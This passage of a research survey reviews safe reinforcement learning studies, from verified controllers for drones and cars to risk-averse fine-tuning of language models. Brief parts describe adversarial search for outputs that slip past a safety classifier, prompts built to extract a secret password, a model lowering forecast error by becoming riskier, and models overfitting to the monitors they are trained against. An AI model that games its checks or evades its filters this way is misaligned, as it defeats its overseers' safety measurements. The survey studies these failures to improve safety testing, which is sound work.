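Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, used an approximate safety value because a barrier based on distance alone would ignore the car's speed. Their margin combines the gap to an obstacle with a limit on how far the car can slide or turn before it becomes unstable. To learn the safety value, they recorded five professional drivers in more than 300 avoidance runs in a real car. Collisions made up about 35% of the trajectories in the resulting data set.

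The policy then learned to steer a simulated car around a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead and back into its lane, on a road with about the grip of packed snow. Training applied a penalty whenever the safety value indicated that the car was no longer guaranteed to stay safe. A multiplier set the weight of the penalty, and a controller adjusted the multiplier according to the size, history and trend of any excess over the penalty limit.

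Jiang and colleagues compared this policy with two variants. One based the cost only on the current margin, and the other kept the safety value but adjusted the multiplier in the ordinary way. None of the three hit the obstacle in tests over ten random seeds. The full method reached the goal every time, compared with 70% for the current-margin variant and 90% for the ordinary-multiplier variant. It also learned faster and to a higher reward than the current-margin variant. The ordinary multiplier caused a sharp drop in reward early in training and larger swings.

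The claim of no collisions is weaker than it looks. If each seed supplied one run, a policy that collides in 26% of runs would still have a 5% chance of recording no collisions. The paper also counts only hitting the obstacle as a collision, so a car that left the road would be recorded only as failing to reach the goal. The paper has no baseline without a safety cost and no count of crashes during training, so it mainly supports the narrower conclusion that looking ahead is more useful than measuring the present distance. Even this conclusion rests on few runs, and a difference as large as 10 out of 10 versus 7 out of 10 would arise by chance about one time in five.

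Jiang and colleagues also tested the policy in a real car at about 15 metres per second, with its stability control switched off. They compared it with a controller that plans a path and follows it. Both avoided the obstacle, but the trained policy had a peak sideways speed of 0.67 metres per second, compared with 1.24 for the controller, and it turned the wheel less than half as far. This was a single comparison, in the scenario used for training.

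### Disturbed dynamics

In *Fuz-RL*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well policies trained to respect a cost budget cope when conditions change. Their method makes copies of each state with increasing amounts of noise and estimates the future reward and cost of each copy. It then combines the estimates, giving more weight to the bad cases. A small network learns the weights, so training doesn't have to search for the worst case at every step.

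The researchers added this method to three existing algorithms. PPOL uses a multiplier, CUP updates the policy cautiously, and CPPO limits the CVaR of the return. In one task, a simulated drone had to follow a path while keeping its height between 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They then disturbed its observations, its motor commands, or its mass and inertia. Each cell below gives the share of constraint violations without and with the method, followed by the average return.

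| Algorithm | Noisy observations | Disturbed commands | Changed mass and inertia |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOL | 48% → 28%; return 218 → 200 | 81% → 64%; return 104 → 99 | 58% → 38%; return 203 → 194 |
| CUP | 4% → 4%; return 151 → 175 | 37% → 33%; return 67 → 112 | 12% → 12%; return 152 → 168 |
| CPPO | 77% → 47%; return 152 → 168 | 72% → 67%; return 76 → 79 | 73% → 59%; return 124 → 151 |

PPOL had fewer violations, but its return fell by between 4% and 8%. The returns of the other two algorithms rose. Across all four tasks in the main comparison, which also included balancing a pole on a cart, the violation rate fell in 29 of 36 cases, stayed the same in 5 and rose in 2. The return rose in 31 of the 36 cases. Wan and colleagues found smaller reductions in violations when they used the method to control the frequency of a simulated power grid.

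These improvements began from a poor starting point, and with disturbed commands the drone still broke its height limits between 33% and 67% of the time. In some cases, the choice of algorithm mattered more than the new method. With noisy observations, CUP had a 4% violation rate without the new method, while PPOL still had a 28% rate with it. CPPO, the algorithm designed for tail risk, did badly, perhaps because a low return is different from a broken height limit.

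A simpler test shows how much reward a fully cautious method gives up. A point had to stay within limits on its position and speed, and the researchers placed high rewards near those limits and just beyond them. A method that guarded against the worst disturbance kept the point within 23.6% of the permitted states and never broke a limit. Fuz-RL earned up to 2.17 times as much reward and stayed safe 97% of the time. The extra reward is probably worth the violations if they only mean that a drone flies slightly too high, but the more cautious method would be better if each violation destroyed the drone.

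### Where the margins came from

Training on a margin reduced failures in most of these comparisons, often with no loss of reward. But the researchers could usually write the margin as a formula, such as the distance to a wall or the height of a drone. They decided what counted as failure, and the simulator supplied the positions and speeds for the formula. In the tests with noise, they also chose the kind of noise.

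Real robots have to estimate these quantities. The humanoid in the obstacle test used a camera, and its software treated each obstacle as a cylinder. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that an image can show an object's shape but leave uncertainty about its mass, its friction and whether the robot is touching it. Real failures can also damage objects or leave the robot unable to continue, so a baseline that crashes in almost every trial is practical only in simulation.

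Some goals have no obvious formula. Gao and colleagues describe a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it in a particular place. The gripper might close without securing the cup because the robot's estimate of the cup's position was out of date, the grip was unsuitable or the movement came too late. Even if every movement succeeds, that doesn't show that the cup is clean. Developers have to decide how to observe cleanliness before they can train a robot to achieve it.

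Of all these methods, intrinsic fear requires the least from designers, who only have to recognise a catastrophe after it happens. However, the agent has to experience catastrophes, and they have to follow soon after the mistakes that cause them. The fear radius was 5 steps in most of the experiments and 20 in the longest. An agent that deletes the wrong file may take thousands of harmless steps before anyone notices that the file is missing. A radius of 20 would put the deletion in the safe buffer, and a radius long enough to include it would also label all those harmless steps as dangerous.

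## Experiments that train and verify the same system

The simulations described so far compared policies mostly by counting failures in test runs. A formal verifier gives a stricter comparison, but it sometimes fails to prove that a safe state is safe. If adding a safety term to training raises the share of states the verifier can prove safe, the policy may have become safer, easier to verify, or both.

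### Proofs as a training target

*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) puts a verifier inside the training loop. Its method, VSRL, looks for a controller that the verifier can prove safe for a set number of steps from every state in a chosen starting region. Training begins with a short horizon and gradually lengthens it. The loss combines the reward, a penalty for violations in simulated runs, and a penalty based on the verifier's bounds on where the system could be. The algorithm also stores states that broke a limit or nearly did, so that training on a longer horizon doesn't undo progress made on a shorter one.

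One controller may not have proofs for the whole region. The method therefore groups the starting states that still lack a proof according to which limit fails, and fine-tunes a copy of the controller for each group. For each run, the system picks a controller that has a proof for the run's starting state. For a simulated drone in three dimensions, a single controller had proofs for 74.7% of the region, and several together had proofs for all of it.

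Wu and colleagues used the same verifier, α,β-CROWN, on VSRL and on six other methods. The proofs for VSRL covered 100% of the starting region in every task.

| Task | Steps to prove | Region proved safe, other methods | Longest proof for the whole region, other methods | Best reward, other methods | Reward, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 88.5–99.8% | 8 steps | 383 | 214 |
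| Avoiding moving vehicles | 50 | 72.0–82.6% | 13 steps | 393 | 401 |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 50 | 0–60.4% | 14 steps | 411 | 401 |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 50 | 0–57.1% | 8 steps | 374 | 364 |
| 3D drone, fixed obstacles | 15 | 0–41.1% | 4 steps | 145 | 122 |

The other six methods also trained for safety, using cost budgets, barrier functions or reachability. The table therefore shows the benefit of training with the verifier, not of safety training in general.

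VSRL lost little reward in three tasks, but it lost 16% in the 3D drone task and 44% in lane following. In lane following, the best of the other methods already had proofs for 99.8% of the region, so VSRL lost that reward to cover the remaining 0.2%. This tradeoff is poor if a violation means drifting slightly too far from the centre of the lane, but it may be worthwhile if a violation means a head-on collision.

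Systems that could not be proved safe often behaved safely anyway. With moving obstacles, one of the other methods kept the 2D drone safe for a whole 500-step episode when starting from 99.7% of the sampled points, yet the verifier could not prove 50 steps of safety for any part of the region. The methods' behaviour differed more on the 3D drone, where the best of the other methods stayed safe when starting from 88.3% of the sampled points, while VSRL never failed.

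VSRL's proofs cover at most 80 of the 500 steps. The evidence for the remaining steps is a test from 10 million starting points that produced no failures. This puts the failure rate below about three in 10 million with 95% confidence. The proofs also use a neural network to approximate the vehicle's motion, so an error in that network could invalidate them for the real vehicle.

Running a verifier throughout training is slow. Wu and colleagues sped it up by reusing earlier results, since the controller changes only slightly with each update. For one part of the lane-following region and a 20-step horizon, this cut the time for 20 rounds of training from 185.5 to 24.8 seconds.

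### Safer, or easier to prove

*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) comes closest to separating verifiability from safety. Each training round runs a fast verifier that encloses the vehicle's possible states in a box at every time step. The loss favours boxes near the goal, penalises overlap with obstacles, and includes a term for the volume of the boxes.

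The researchers trained two controllers for a simulated wheeled vehicle, weighting the volume term at 4 for one and 0.05 for the other. The two behaved almost identically in sampled runs, but the boxes were much tighter with the larger weight. A policy can therefore become much easier to prove safe without becoming noticeably safer. Verifiability is still useful because a fast verifier can repeat the check while the vehicle is moving and the obstacles change.

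In another experiment, a simple linear controller avoided both obstacles in every sampled run, but its boxes were so loose that they overlapped one obstacle, which prevented a proof of safety. A small neural network trained with the same loss reached the goal in 24 steps, and its boxes stayed clear of both obstacles.

Another loss term encourages the boxes to stop moving late in the run. In one experiment, the box at step 23 lay entirely inside the box at step 22. Any vehicle in the step-22 box therefore stays in it forever, so a finite calculation gives a guarantee with no time limit.

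On a standard test system, training took 44.5 seconds, compared with 187.6 for an earlier method that estimated gradients numerically. Chaudhury and colleagues note that their loss terms are only penalties, so training can end with a policy that breaks the specification, and the final check is still necessary.

### Returning counterexamples to training

Jin, Tian and colleagues, in *Trainify* (2022), argue that verifying only after training finds faults late and often gives no decision. They also see no evidence that repeatedly retraining and verifying an ordinary network improves it, because each change to the network can affect its properties unpredictably. Their alternative changes what the network sees:

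1. Divide the possible states into a few large boxes.
2. Train a network that receives only the current box, so it takes the same action everywhere in that box.
3. Work out which boxes can lead to which others, and check the required properties on this finite map.
4. If a property fails, split the boxes in the counterexample into smaller ones and resume training.
5. Stop when every property holds.

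For a car in a valley, one box might contain all positions from −1.0 to −0.8 and all velocities from −0.5 to −0.3. If the car breaks a rule there, the algorithm replaces that box with four smaller ones, and the network can learn a different action for each. The method requires known equations of motion without randomness. It works best on small problems because halving a box along every dimension gives 4 boxes for the car but 4,096 for a drone with 12 state variables.

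A verifier that takes a long time to find a single counterexample gives the learner little to train on. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, instead use the verifier to measure how far the policy is from satisfying a property. Suppose the output must stay above 0 for certain inputs. If the verifier can prove only that it stays above −5, the gap is 5, and if later training raises the provable limit to −2, the gap falls to 2. Their method, Reintrainer, sets the penalty using this gap and the depth of each violation, which gives the learner something like a margin.

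Yang and colleagues compared the final policies from Reintrainer, Trainify and ordinary training on six small control tasks, each with one safety or goal-reaching property. Reintrainer's policies satisfied all six properties, while those from Trainify and ordinary training satisfied the same three. Reintrainer's average reward matched or exceeded that of ordinary training in every task. Trainify's loop should end only when every property holds, so its failures suggest either that the runs stopped early or that the two teams did not verify exactly the same thing.

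Yang and colleagues prove that their penalties do not change which policy is optimal, which may explain why the method lost no reward. If so, the method can help training find an optimal policy that satisfies the property, but it cannot stop a policy that breaks the property from being optimal when that policy earns the most reward. A harder test would use a task where safety and reward conflict.

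Failures during ordinary training can serve the same purpose as counterexamples. In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024) record a small area around the state just before each violation. Each later episode starts in one of these areas with probability ε, which falls as training proceeds. This gives the agent repeated practice in situations it handled badly, but the method requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

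The researchers then used a verifier to measure the share of each of three such areas where a navigating robot would choose a movement that causes a collision. They averaged the results over 50 training runs per method. Each cell gives that share without the extra practice, then with it.

| Training method | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a penalty | 0.012% → 0.007% | 0.017% → 0.011% | 0.59% → 0.22% |
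| TRPO with a penalty | 0.015% → 0.014% | 0.69% → 0.67% | 0.8% → 1% |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.013% → 0.006% | 0.05% → 0% | 0.1% → 0.012% |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.00005% → 0.0004% | 0.012% → 0.007% | 0.58% → 0.46% |

The share fell in ten of the twelve comparisons. PPO clearly benefited, but the results for TRPO were mixed. The comparison favours the new method, because the three areas came from the training of agents that used it.

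Adding extra practice to PPO with a multiplier cut the share of training steps over the cost limit from 57% to 4% for a hopping robot, but raised it from 44% to 59% for a power grid. Starting from an unstable grid evidently caused more violations than it prevented. On the hopping robot and a running one, multiplier training without the extra practice ended with higher reward, which Marzari and colleagues attribute to the freedom to break limits while exploring.

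In *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025) use the size of the violating region as the penalty, so the agent also learns about the states surrounding a near miss. Calculating that size exactly would be too slow during training, so they estimate it by sampling, with a probabilistic guarantee on the estimate. Their agents performed better and encountered fewer unsafe states than agents trained with existing methods.

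### Verifying risk-averse policies

None of these studies used a risk measure, but He, Huang and colleagues (2026) did in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*. They trained a robot to cross a small arena with eight obstacles and used the verifier only after training. Each step within half a metre of an obstacle had a cost of 1, and their method, VIA, limits the average cost over the worst 10% of runs.

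After training, the researchers assumed a small error in the robot's observations and calculated bounds on the actions it could take in each state. They simulated nine actions from within those bounds, each for one control interval, and a state passed if none of them caused a collision. The bounds are guaranteed to hold for the assumed error, but the test could miss collisions that come from untested actions or happen after the interval.

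| Method | Safety term in training | Runs with a collision | Average cost | States that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | None | 15.0% | Not reported | 98.4% |
| TD7 | None | 12.0% | Not reported | 95.1% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Expected cost | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% |
| RCPO | Expected cost | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| WCSAC | CVaR | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| VIA | CVaR | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

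VIA had the fewest collisions, the highest pass rate and the highest success rate (98.3%). He et al. emphasise that RCPO had a lower average cost than VIA but also a lower pass rate, so ranking policies by average cost can be misleading.

TD3, which had no safety term, had the second-highest pass rate, after VIA. Adding a safety term, even a CVaR limit, did not reliably make a policy pass more often. VIA's lead over TD3 was 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance, given five training runs per method and a spread of 0.6 to 0.8 points between runs.

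The pass rate is also a weak guide to collisions, because it counts states and not runs. In VIA's runs that ended in a collision, 94.4% of the states had passed. When the researchers moved the policy to a real robot for 500 trials, the collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8.0%, while the pass rate only went from 99.1% to 99.2%. He and colleagues take the stable pass rate as evidence that the safety margins carried over, but it could equally mean that the check misses whatever caused the additional collisions.

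The check took 2.5 seconds per state on ten processor threads, or almost four minutes per run. Every method had to use a network with hidden layers of only 26 units to make the check feasible.

### Adding robustness after training

All this work assumes that developers can retrain the policy. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) instead leaves the trained agent unchanged and adds caution when it acts. The method starts with an agent that has learned a model of its environment as well as a policy. Before each action, a planner uses that model to simulate several steps ahead. It shifts every predicted state, within a fixed radius, towards whatever the agent values least, then picks the action that does best under these pessimistic predictions.

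The planner can make mistakes if it relies on the model in unfamiliar states. The agent therefore uses several learned models and stops a simulation when they disagree too much. Without this precaution, the method did worse than the original agent in one of the two test environments.

Herremans and colleagues changed the weight and friction of a simulated hopping robot, and the damping and gearing of a simulated arm. In every case, performance declined less with the planner than without it. For the arm, planning with ordinary predictions provided much of the benefit, but in other tests only planning with pessimistic predictions helped.

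The experiments show a real gain, but they include no agent trained for robustness, so they do not show how much of the gap between ordinary and robust training the method closes. The method also comes with no guarantee. It is pessimistic about the reward that the original policy expects, so it protects safety only where a dangerous state also has a low value. This is true for a hopping robot, which earns no further reward once it falls.

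Developers can choose the amount of caution after training and change it later, but this makes the agent slower. Each decision for the hopping robot took between 0.09 and 0.15 seconds on a powerful graphics processor. Those timings are for simulations of 20 steps, but the settings listed for the experiments used 40.

### Training for accurate forecasts

Verifiers cannot yet handle networks the size of a modern language model. Developers can instead use Jones and colleagues' forecasts, which extend a line through the highest risk scores in a test. Schwarzer and Niekum found these forecasts too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They propose changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate.

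They first divide the forecast error into parts:

- **Rank error** comes from the luck of which queries are in the test. Apart from its scale, it has the same distribution for every model. With the ten highest scores and the usual way of plotting them, it tends to make the forecast too high.
- **Curvature error** arises when the tail bends. An upward bend makes the forecast too low, and a downward bend makes it too high.
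- **Occupancy error** arises when the test lacks a rare, risky kind of query, and always makes the forecast too low.

Suppose the highest score rises by 1 with every tenfold increase in queries and reaches 3 in a test of 1,000. The forecast for 100,000 queries is then 5. If the tail bends upwards beyond the test, so that each further tenfold increase adds 1.5, the true figure is 6. Now suppose the tail is straight, but one query in 20,000 scores 8. The test has a 95% chance of containing none of these, while 100,000 queries will contain about five, so the forecast is 3 too low. A better method of extrapolating would not fix this, because the test scores show no sign of these rare queries.

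Curvature and occupancy errors depend on the model's own scores, so training can reduce them. Each training step randomly splits a large set of queries into a small test set and a large set that represents deployment. It then uses the test set to forecast the highest deployment scores and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

A model could also make the forecast more accurate by becoming riskier. For example, if the forecast is too low, raising the risk on common queries would raise the forecast. In one run without protection against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore use a mask that lets each score influence the update only when this would lower that score. Because all the scores depend on the same network, an update can still raise some of them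 indirectly, so they also measured the risk directly in every experiment.

In the password game, a language model must keep a password secret from users who ask for it. About 0.3% of the prompts were unusually effective, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords kept out of training, the new method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training directly against leaks reduced it by a factor of less than 6, as did correcting the forecast without changing the model. Both kinds of training made the model about equally safe, reducing the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the new method's advantage was its more accurate forecast.

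The results were closer in a gridworld where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for maximising the return. After a correction fitted on the training layouts, the factors were 52 for the new method and 26 for the other. The new method also improved the average return by 27%, compared with 18%, and reduced the worst shortfall in return by more than maximising the return did.

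In another version of the gridworld experiment, the researchers estimated each risk score from between one and sixteen sampled runs instead of using exact scores, and the error still fell by factors of 6.5 to 29.7. This is encouraging for agents, because developers usually have to estimate an agent's risk from runs.

Training was harder with real prompts. The first attempts, which used toxic prompts, ruined the models' ordinary replies, whether the aim was to improve the forecast or lower the risk. A version designed to change the model as little as possible kept the replies normal and reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2. The forecast improved on 33 of the 40 prompt sets held out from training.

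### Training on the check

A test can help train a system and then no longer be useful for estimating the remaining risk. Suppose a policy has 100 faults and a test can detect 90 of them. If training removes all 90, the policy is much safer, but the test finds no faults even though ten remain. Training may also add faults that the test cannot detect, so a policy could get a perfect score despite having become worse.

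Keeping another test out of training helps with both problems. If it independently detects 90% of faults, it will find about nine of the remaining ten. Schwarzer and Niekum recommend this kind of check and applied it to their own models. Training improved five forecasting methods it had never used, by factors of 153 to 632. But those methods used the same scores, which came from the first token of each reply. The test of longer replies, in which the trained models leaked nothing, was more independent, so it is better evidence.

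A proof about a policy is valid however the developer obtained the policy, so VSRL can use the same verifier for training and for the final check. The proof still depends on the verifier being correct, and training that searches for provable policies might find one that passes only because of a bug. A second verifier would guard against that.

A trained system can also satisfy a property without doing what its designer wanted. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, a controller had to swing a pendulum upright, and the property prohibited a large torque near the top. A controller that never moves the pendulum satisfies that property.

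He et al. combine proven bounds on a robot's actions with a collision test on nine sampled actions, and they suggest feeding the verification results back into training. The bounds would remain valid, but the collision test might become less informative, because training could improve those nine actions without improving the others.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) advises developers to keep monitors decorrelated from training methods, since monitors are mainly meant to catch the failures that training did not remove. According to the paper, monitoring and pre-deployment testing can generally share techniques. It also discusses choosing between versions of a model by how often a monitor raises an alarm, which might favour a version whose faults the monitor misses. The expected effect is minor, which seems reasonable when there are only a few versions,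 because choosing one of them gives the monitor's errors much less influence than thousands of training steps would.

Developers can also train for easier monitoring without training against a particular monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports doing this for language models' written reasoning, and recommends evaluating with monitors that were not used in development. Google DeepMind proposes using failures found by monitors to improve later training. That would fix real faults, but the same monitors would then be less informative about the faults that remain. Developers would therefore need to keep at least one other check out of training.

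## Experiments on language models that write text

Unlike a drone's distance from a wall, which a simulator can calculate, a text's distance from harm has no formula. Researchers who train language models for safety therefore need a learned estimate of that distance, which they usually get by training a second network to score text. Many then use the same network to evaluate the trained model.

### Learning from preferences

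Most of these experiments build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps, as Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, explain. Developers first fine-tune a model on good example answers. They then ask people to choose between pairs of answers to the same prompt, and train a reward model r so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

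1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the model to raise its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. For each answer the penalty is β·log(π/π_ref), where π and π_ref are the answer's probabilities under the new model and the fine-tuned one. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times as likely loses about 0.46 points. The penalty discourages the model from producing strange text that happens to score well.

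Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the need for the separate reward model. When the last step of RLHF is solved optimally, an answer's reward equals β·log(π/π_ref) plus a number that depends only on the prompt. That number cancels out when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so developers can replace r with β·log(π/π_ref) in the formula above and train the language model directly on the pairs. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the other raises the formula's result from 50% to 53.5%.

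Neither method provides a margin, because the formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, so no particular score marks the point where harm begins. Researchers have tried several substitutes. A cost model learns from comparisons and from safe and unsafe labels, and the labels give its scores a zero point. Tail methods treat the lowest-scoring fraction of answers as the bad ones. Other methods learn a boundary between safe and unsafe hidden states, the vectors a network computes as it processes each word.

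The two kinds of training also miss different failures. RLHF trains the model on answers it generates during training, so it directly corrects a bad answer only if the model produces it. DPO usually trains the model on a fixed set of answer pairs, so it doesn't directly correct a bad answer that is missing from the set.

### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made an early attempt at very high reliability in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). The system received a few sentences of a story and had to continue it without any character being injured. One network proposed continuations, and a classifier rejected those it rated too likely to contain an injury. Contractors then acted as Christiano's adversary by searching for continuations that contained injuries but that the classifier would accept, and the researchers trained the classifier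 on these examples. Some contractors had a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

Adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The researchers could also set a very strict threshold without noticeably reducing the quality of the stories.

In a later retrospective, the team wrote that the project had fallen well short of its aim of building a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. Random sampling still found failures, and adversarial training had not reduced their rate. The team did not count this as evidence against the approach, because poor choices in their training process could explain it. But the result shows that the time an adversary needs to find a failure is a poor measure of the failure rate in ordinary use.

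### Tuning for the worst cases

Chaudhary and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the lowest-scoring part of each batch. The model had to finish film reviews positively, and online comments and other web text without toxicity. Classifiers scored the sentiment and toxicity. The table shows average scores on the worst prompts, where higher is better. It also shows perplexity, where lower is better because it means the model assigns a higher probability to good human-written reviews.

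| Training | Reviews, sentiment | Comments, non-toxicity | Web text, non-toxicity | Reviews, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 | 44.0 |
| Good examples only | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 | 39.6 |
| RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 | 44.3 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 | 47.4 |

Risk-averse training beat ordinary RLHF on all three tasks. The gains on toxicity were large compared with the variation between the three training runs, but the gain on reviews could be due to chance. Perplexity rose by 7%. In a single run with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the sentiment score rose from −1.51 to −1.11 and perplexity rose by 4%.

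Chaudhary and colleagues report that risk-averse training scored better than RLHF on average across all prompts, not just on the worst ones. The classifiers' sentiment scores are a questionable measure, though, because a continuation can score well even when it reverses the prompt's opinion in a way a reader would find odd. One prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, and ended with "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved", which scored 0.69, while the RLHF model's continuation scored −1.50.

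"Worst" here also refers to prompts. The researchers picked out the most negative or toxic prompts and averaged the scores of the answers to them, so a model that answered every prompt terribly once in 10,000 tries and well otherwise would still score very well.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead define the tail as the worst fraction of answers to each prompt, and make that fraction adjustable after training. The chosen fraction is an input to the model and determines how it mixes five small sets of extra weights, which add about 1% to the model's size. A second network predicts the cutoff score for each prompt and fraction.

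The researchers trained this model on fractions from 10% to 90% and tested it on fractions in between, alongside models trained for a single fraction. Most of the results are for Pythia-70M, a very small model with 70 million parameters. The safety scores come from a cost model, and the review scores are a classifier's probability that the sentiment is positive.

| Trained on | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
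|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable fraction | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On reviews, caution seems to make bad answers better and typical ones slightly worse, although scores varied by about 0.25 between training runs, so the small drop in typical answers could be chance. On safety, the model trained on the worst 10% did better on both bad and typical answers. This gain is less impressive than it looks, because the score measures only harmlessness, and a model that refused every request might do well on it.

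The adjustable model matched or beat both of the others, so developers can store one model instead of several. They still have to choose the fraction, and Liu and colleagues say they have no general procedure for choosing it. None of the models trained on less than the worst 10% of answers. If one answer in 10,000 is catastrophic, catastrophic answers make up only a thousandth of that 10%.

### Sampling rare bad answers more often

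A batch without failures gives a risk-averse learner nothing to correct. RePULSe, the method of Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, trains a second language model to produce the failures. This sampler aims to generate each answer y in proportion to

p(y) · exp(−β·r(y)),

where p(y) is the answer's probability under the main model, r(y) is its reward and β now controls how strongly the sampler favours low rewards. Suppose the main model gives a good answer, with a reward of 5, in 99.9% of cases and a bad one, with a reward of −5, in the other 0.1%. With β = 1, the bad answer makes up about 96% of what the sampler should produce. Training then lowers the main model's probability of giving the sampled answers, while ordinary reinforcement learning maintains its average reward.

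The factor p(y) keeps the sampler focused on mistakes that the main model might really make. Zhao and colleagues also chose a training objective that pushes the sampler to produce many kinds of bad answer, because a sampler that repeated one insult would train the main model to avoid only that insult.

The researchers first tested the idea on a problem small enough that they could calculate probabilities exactly. A small model had to continue "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and they added up the probability of every continuation containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first, but then only slightly. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower probability, with almost the same average reward.

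The larger experiments used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters and a mix of ordinary and hostile prompts. An answer counted as bad if its reward fell below a threshold, set low enough that most answers below it were egregious. Because RePULSe needs two sets of samples, the researchers gave its main model half as many updates as the alternatives received. RePULSe still achieved a better combination of average reward and bad-answer rate, particularly when the bad-answer rate was low. It also seemed to resist an automated attack that adds a string of optimised tokens to a prompt, but that test used only ten prompts.

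Zhao and colleagues are concerned about failures as rare as one in a million, but their tests could not measure such rates. They sampled 10,000 answers from each 1-billion-parameter model, so even if none were bad, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%.

The benefit also depends on how much training the main model still needs. When the penalty for moving away from the original model was weaker, training took longer to converge. RePULSe then beat the alternatives after the same number of passes through the data, but did far worse than alternatives given twice as many passes. The sampler may also have too little to learn from if the main model rarely gives bad answers to begin with. Developers who use this method on a capable model also train a second model to be harmful, which somebody could steal.

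### Cost budgets for text

Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues published in 2024, trains a language model to be helpful while keeping its harm score under a set limit. A reward model scores helpfulness, a cost model scores harm, and a multiplier sets how much the harm score counts.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, criticise both the cost model and the multiplier. The cost model learns partly from comparisons, which must count one answer as more harmful even when both are harmless. Training then pushes that answer's score up, possibly past zero into the unsafe range. Labels push the score back down, but comparisons quickly outnumber them as answers are added. Five answers have five labels and ten possible comparisons, while 20 answers have 20 labels and 190 possible comparisons.

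They also found that the cost model reacts to alarming words. It rated one refusal unsafe, apparently because the refusal called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". A model trained against this cost model could learn to avoid certain subjects rather than avoid harm. The replacement cost model's only training data is 2,500 labels.

Their objection to the multiplier is the one Lu and colleagues raised, that its guarantees do not cover the single model that developers deploy. Pandit and colleagues use a fixed penalty instead:

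J_r − λ · max{0, J_c − d}.

As before, J_r and J_c are the average reward and cost, and d is the budget. If rewards lie between 0 and R, setting λ to at least R/ε ensures that the best policy for this objective exceeds the budget by at most ε. In the two-route example with a 1% budget, any λ above 40 makes the coin-toss policy the single best one. Using the fast route more often improves the objective until the policy reaches the budget, and after that the added penalty exceeds the added reward. The quadratic penalty left the policy permanently over budget.

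Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee still concerns an average over answers. It also applies only if training finds the best policy. In practice, they chose λ by trial. When a batch's average cost is below the budget, the fixed penalty is zero and does not correct a single terrible answer among many harmless ones. With a multiplier above zero, that answer's cost would still count.

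The results depend heavily on how the answers are scored. On 120 new prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, the new cost model classified 98 of the Safe RLHF model's answers as unsafe, compared with 14 from the model trained with the new method. The difference was smaller when human judges compared the two models on 1,172 prompts. They preferred the new model for harmlessness in 677 cases and the Safe RLHF model in 455, with 40 ties. For helpfulness, they preferred the new model in 602 cases and the Safe RLHF model in 503, with 67 ties. Against SACPO, a more recent method that also treats safety as a constraint, the new model led on harmlessness by 554 to 509, a difference that could be due to chance.

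Because the new method changes both the cost model and the penalty, these comparisons do not show which change helped. Training a model with the new cost model but an ordinary multiplier would separate the two effects.

### Robustness to different preferences

Xu and colleagues propose a distributionally robust version of DPO to address a different problem, which is that a model's users may not share the preferences of the people who supplied its training data. Their uncertainty set contains distributions of prompts, answers and choices close to the one in the data, and training minimises the loss under whichever of these distributions makes it highest.

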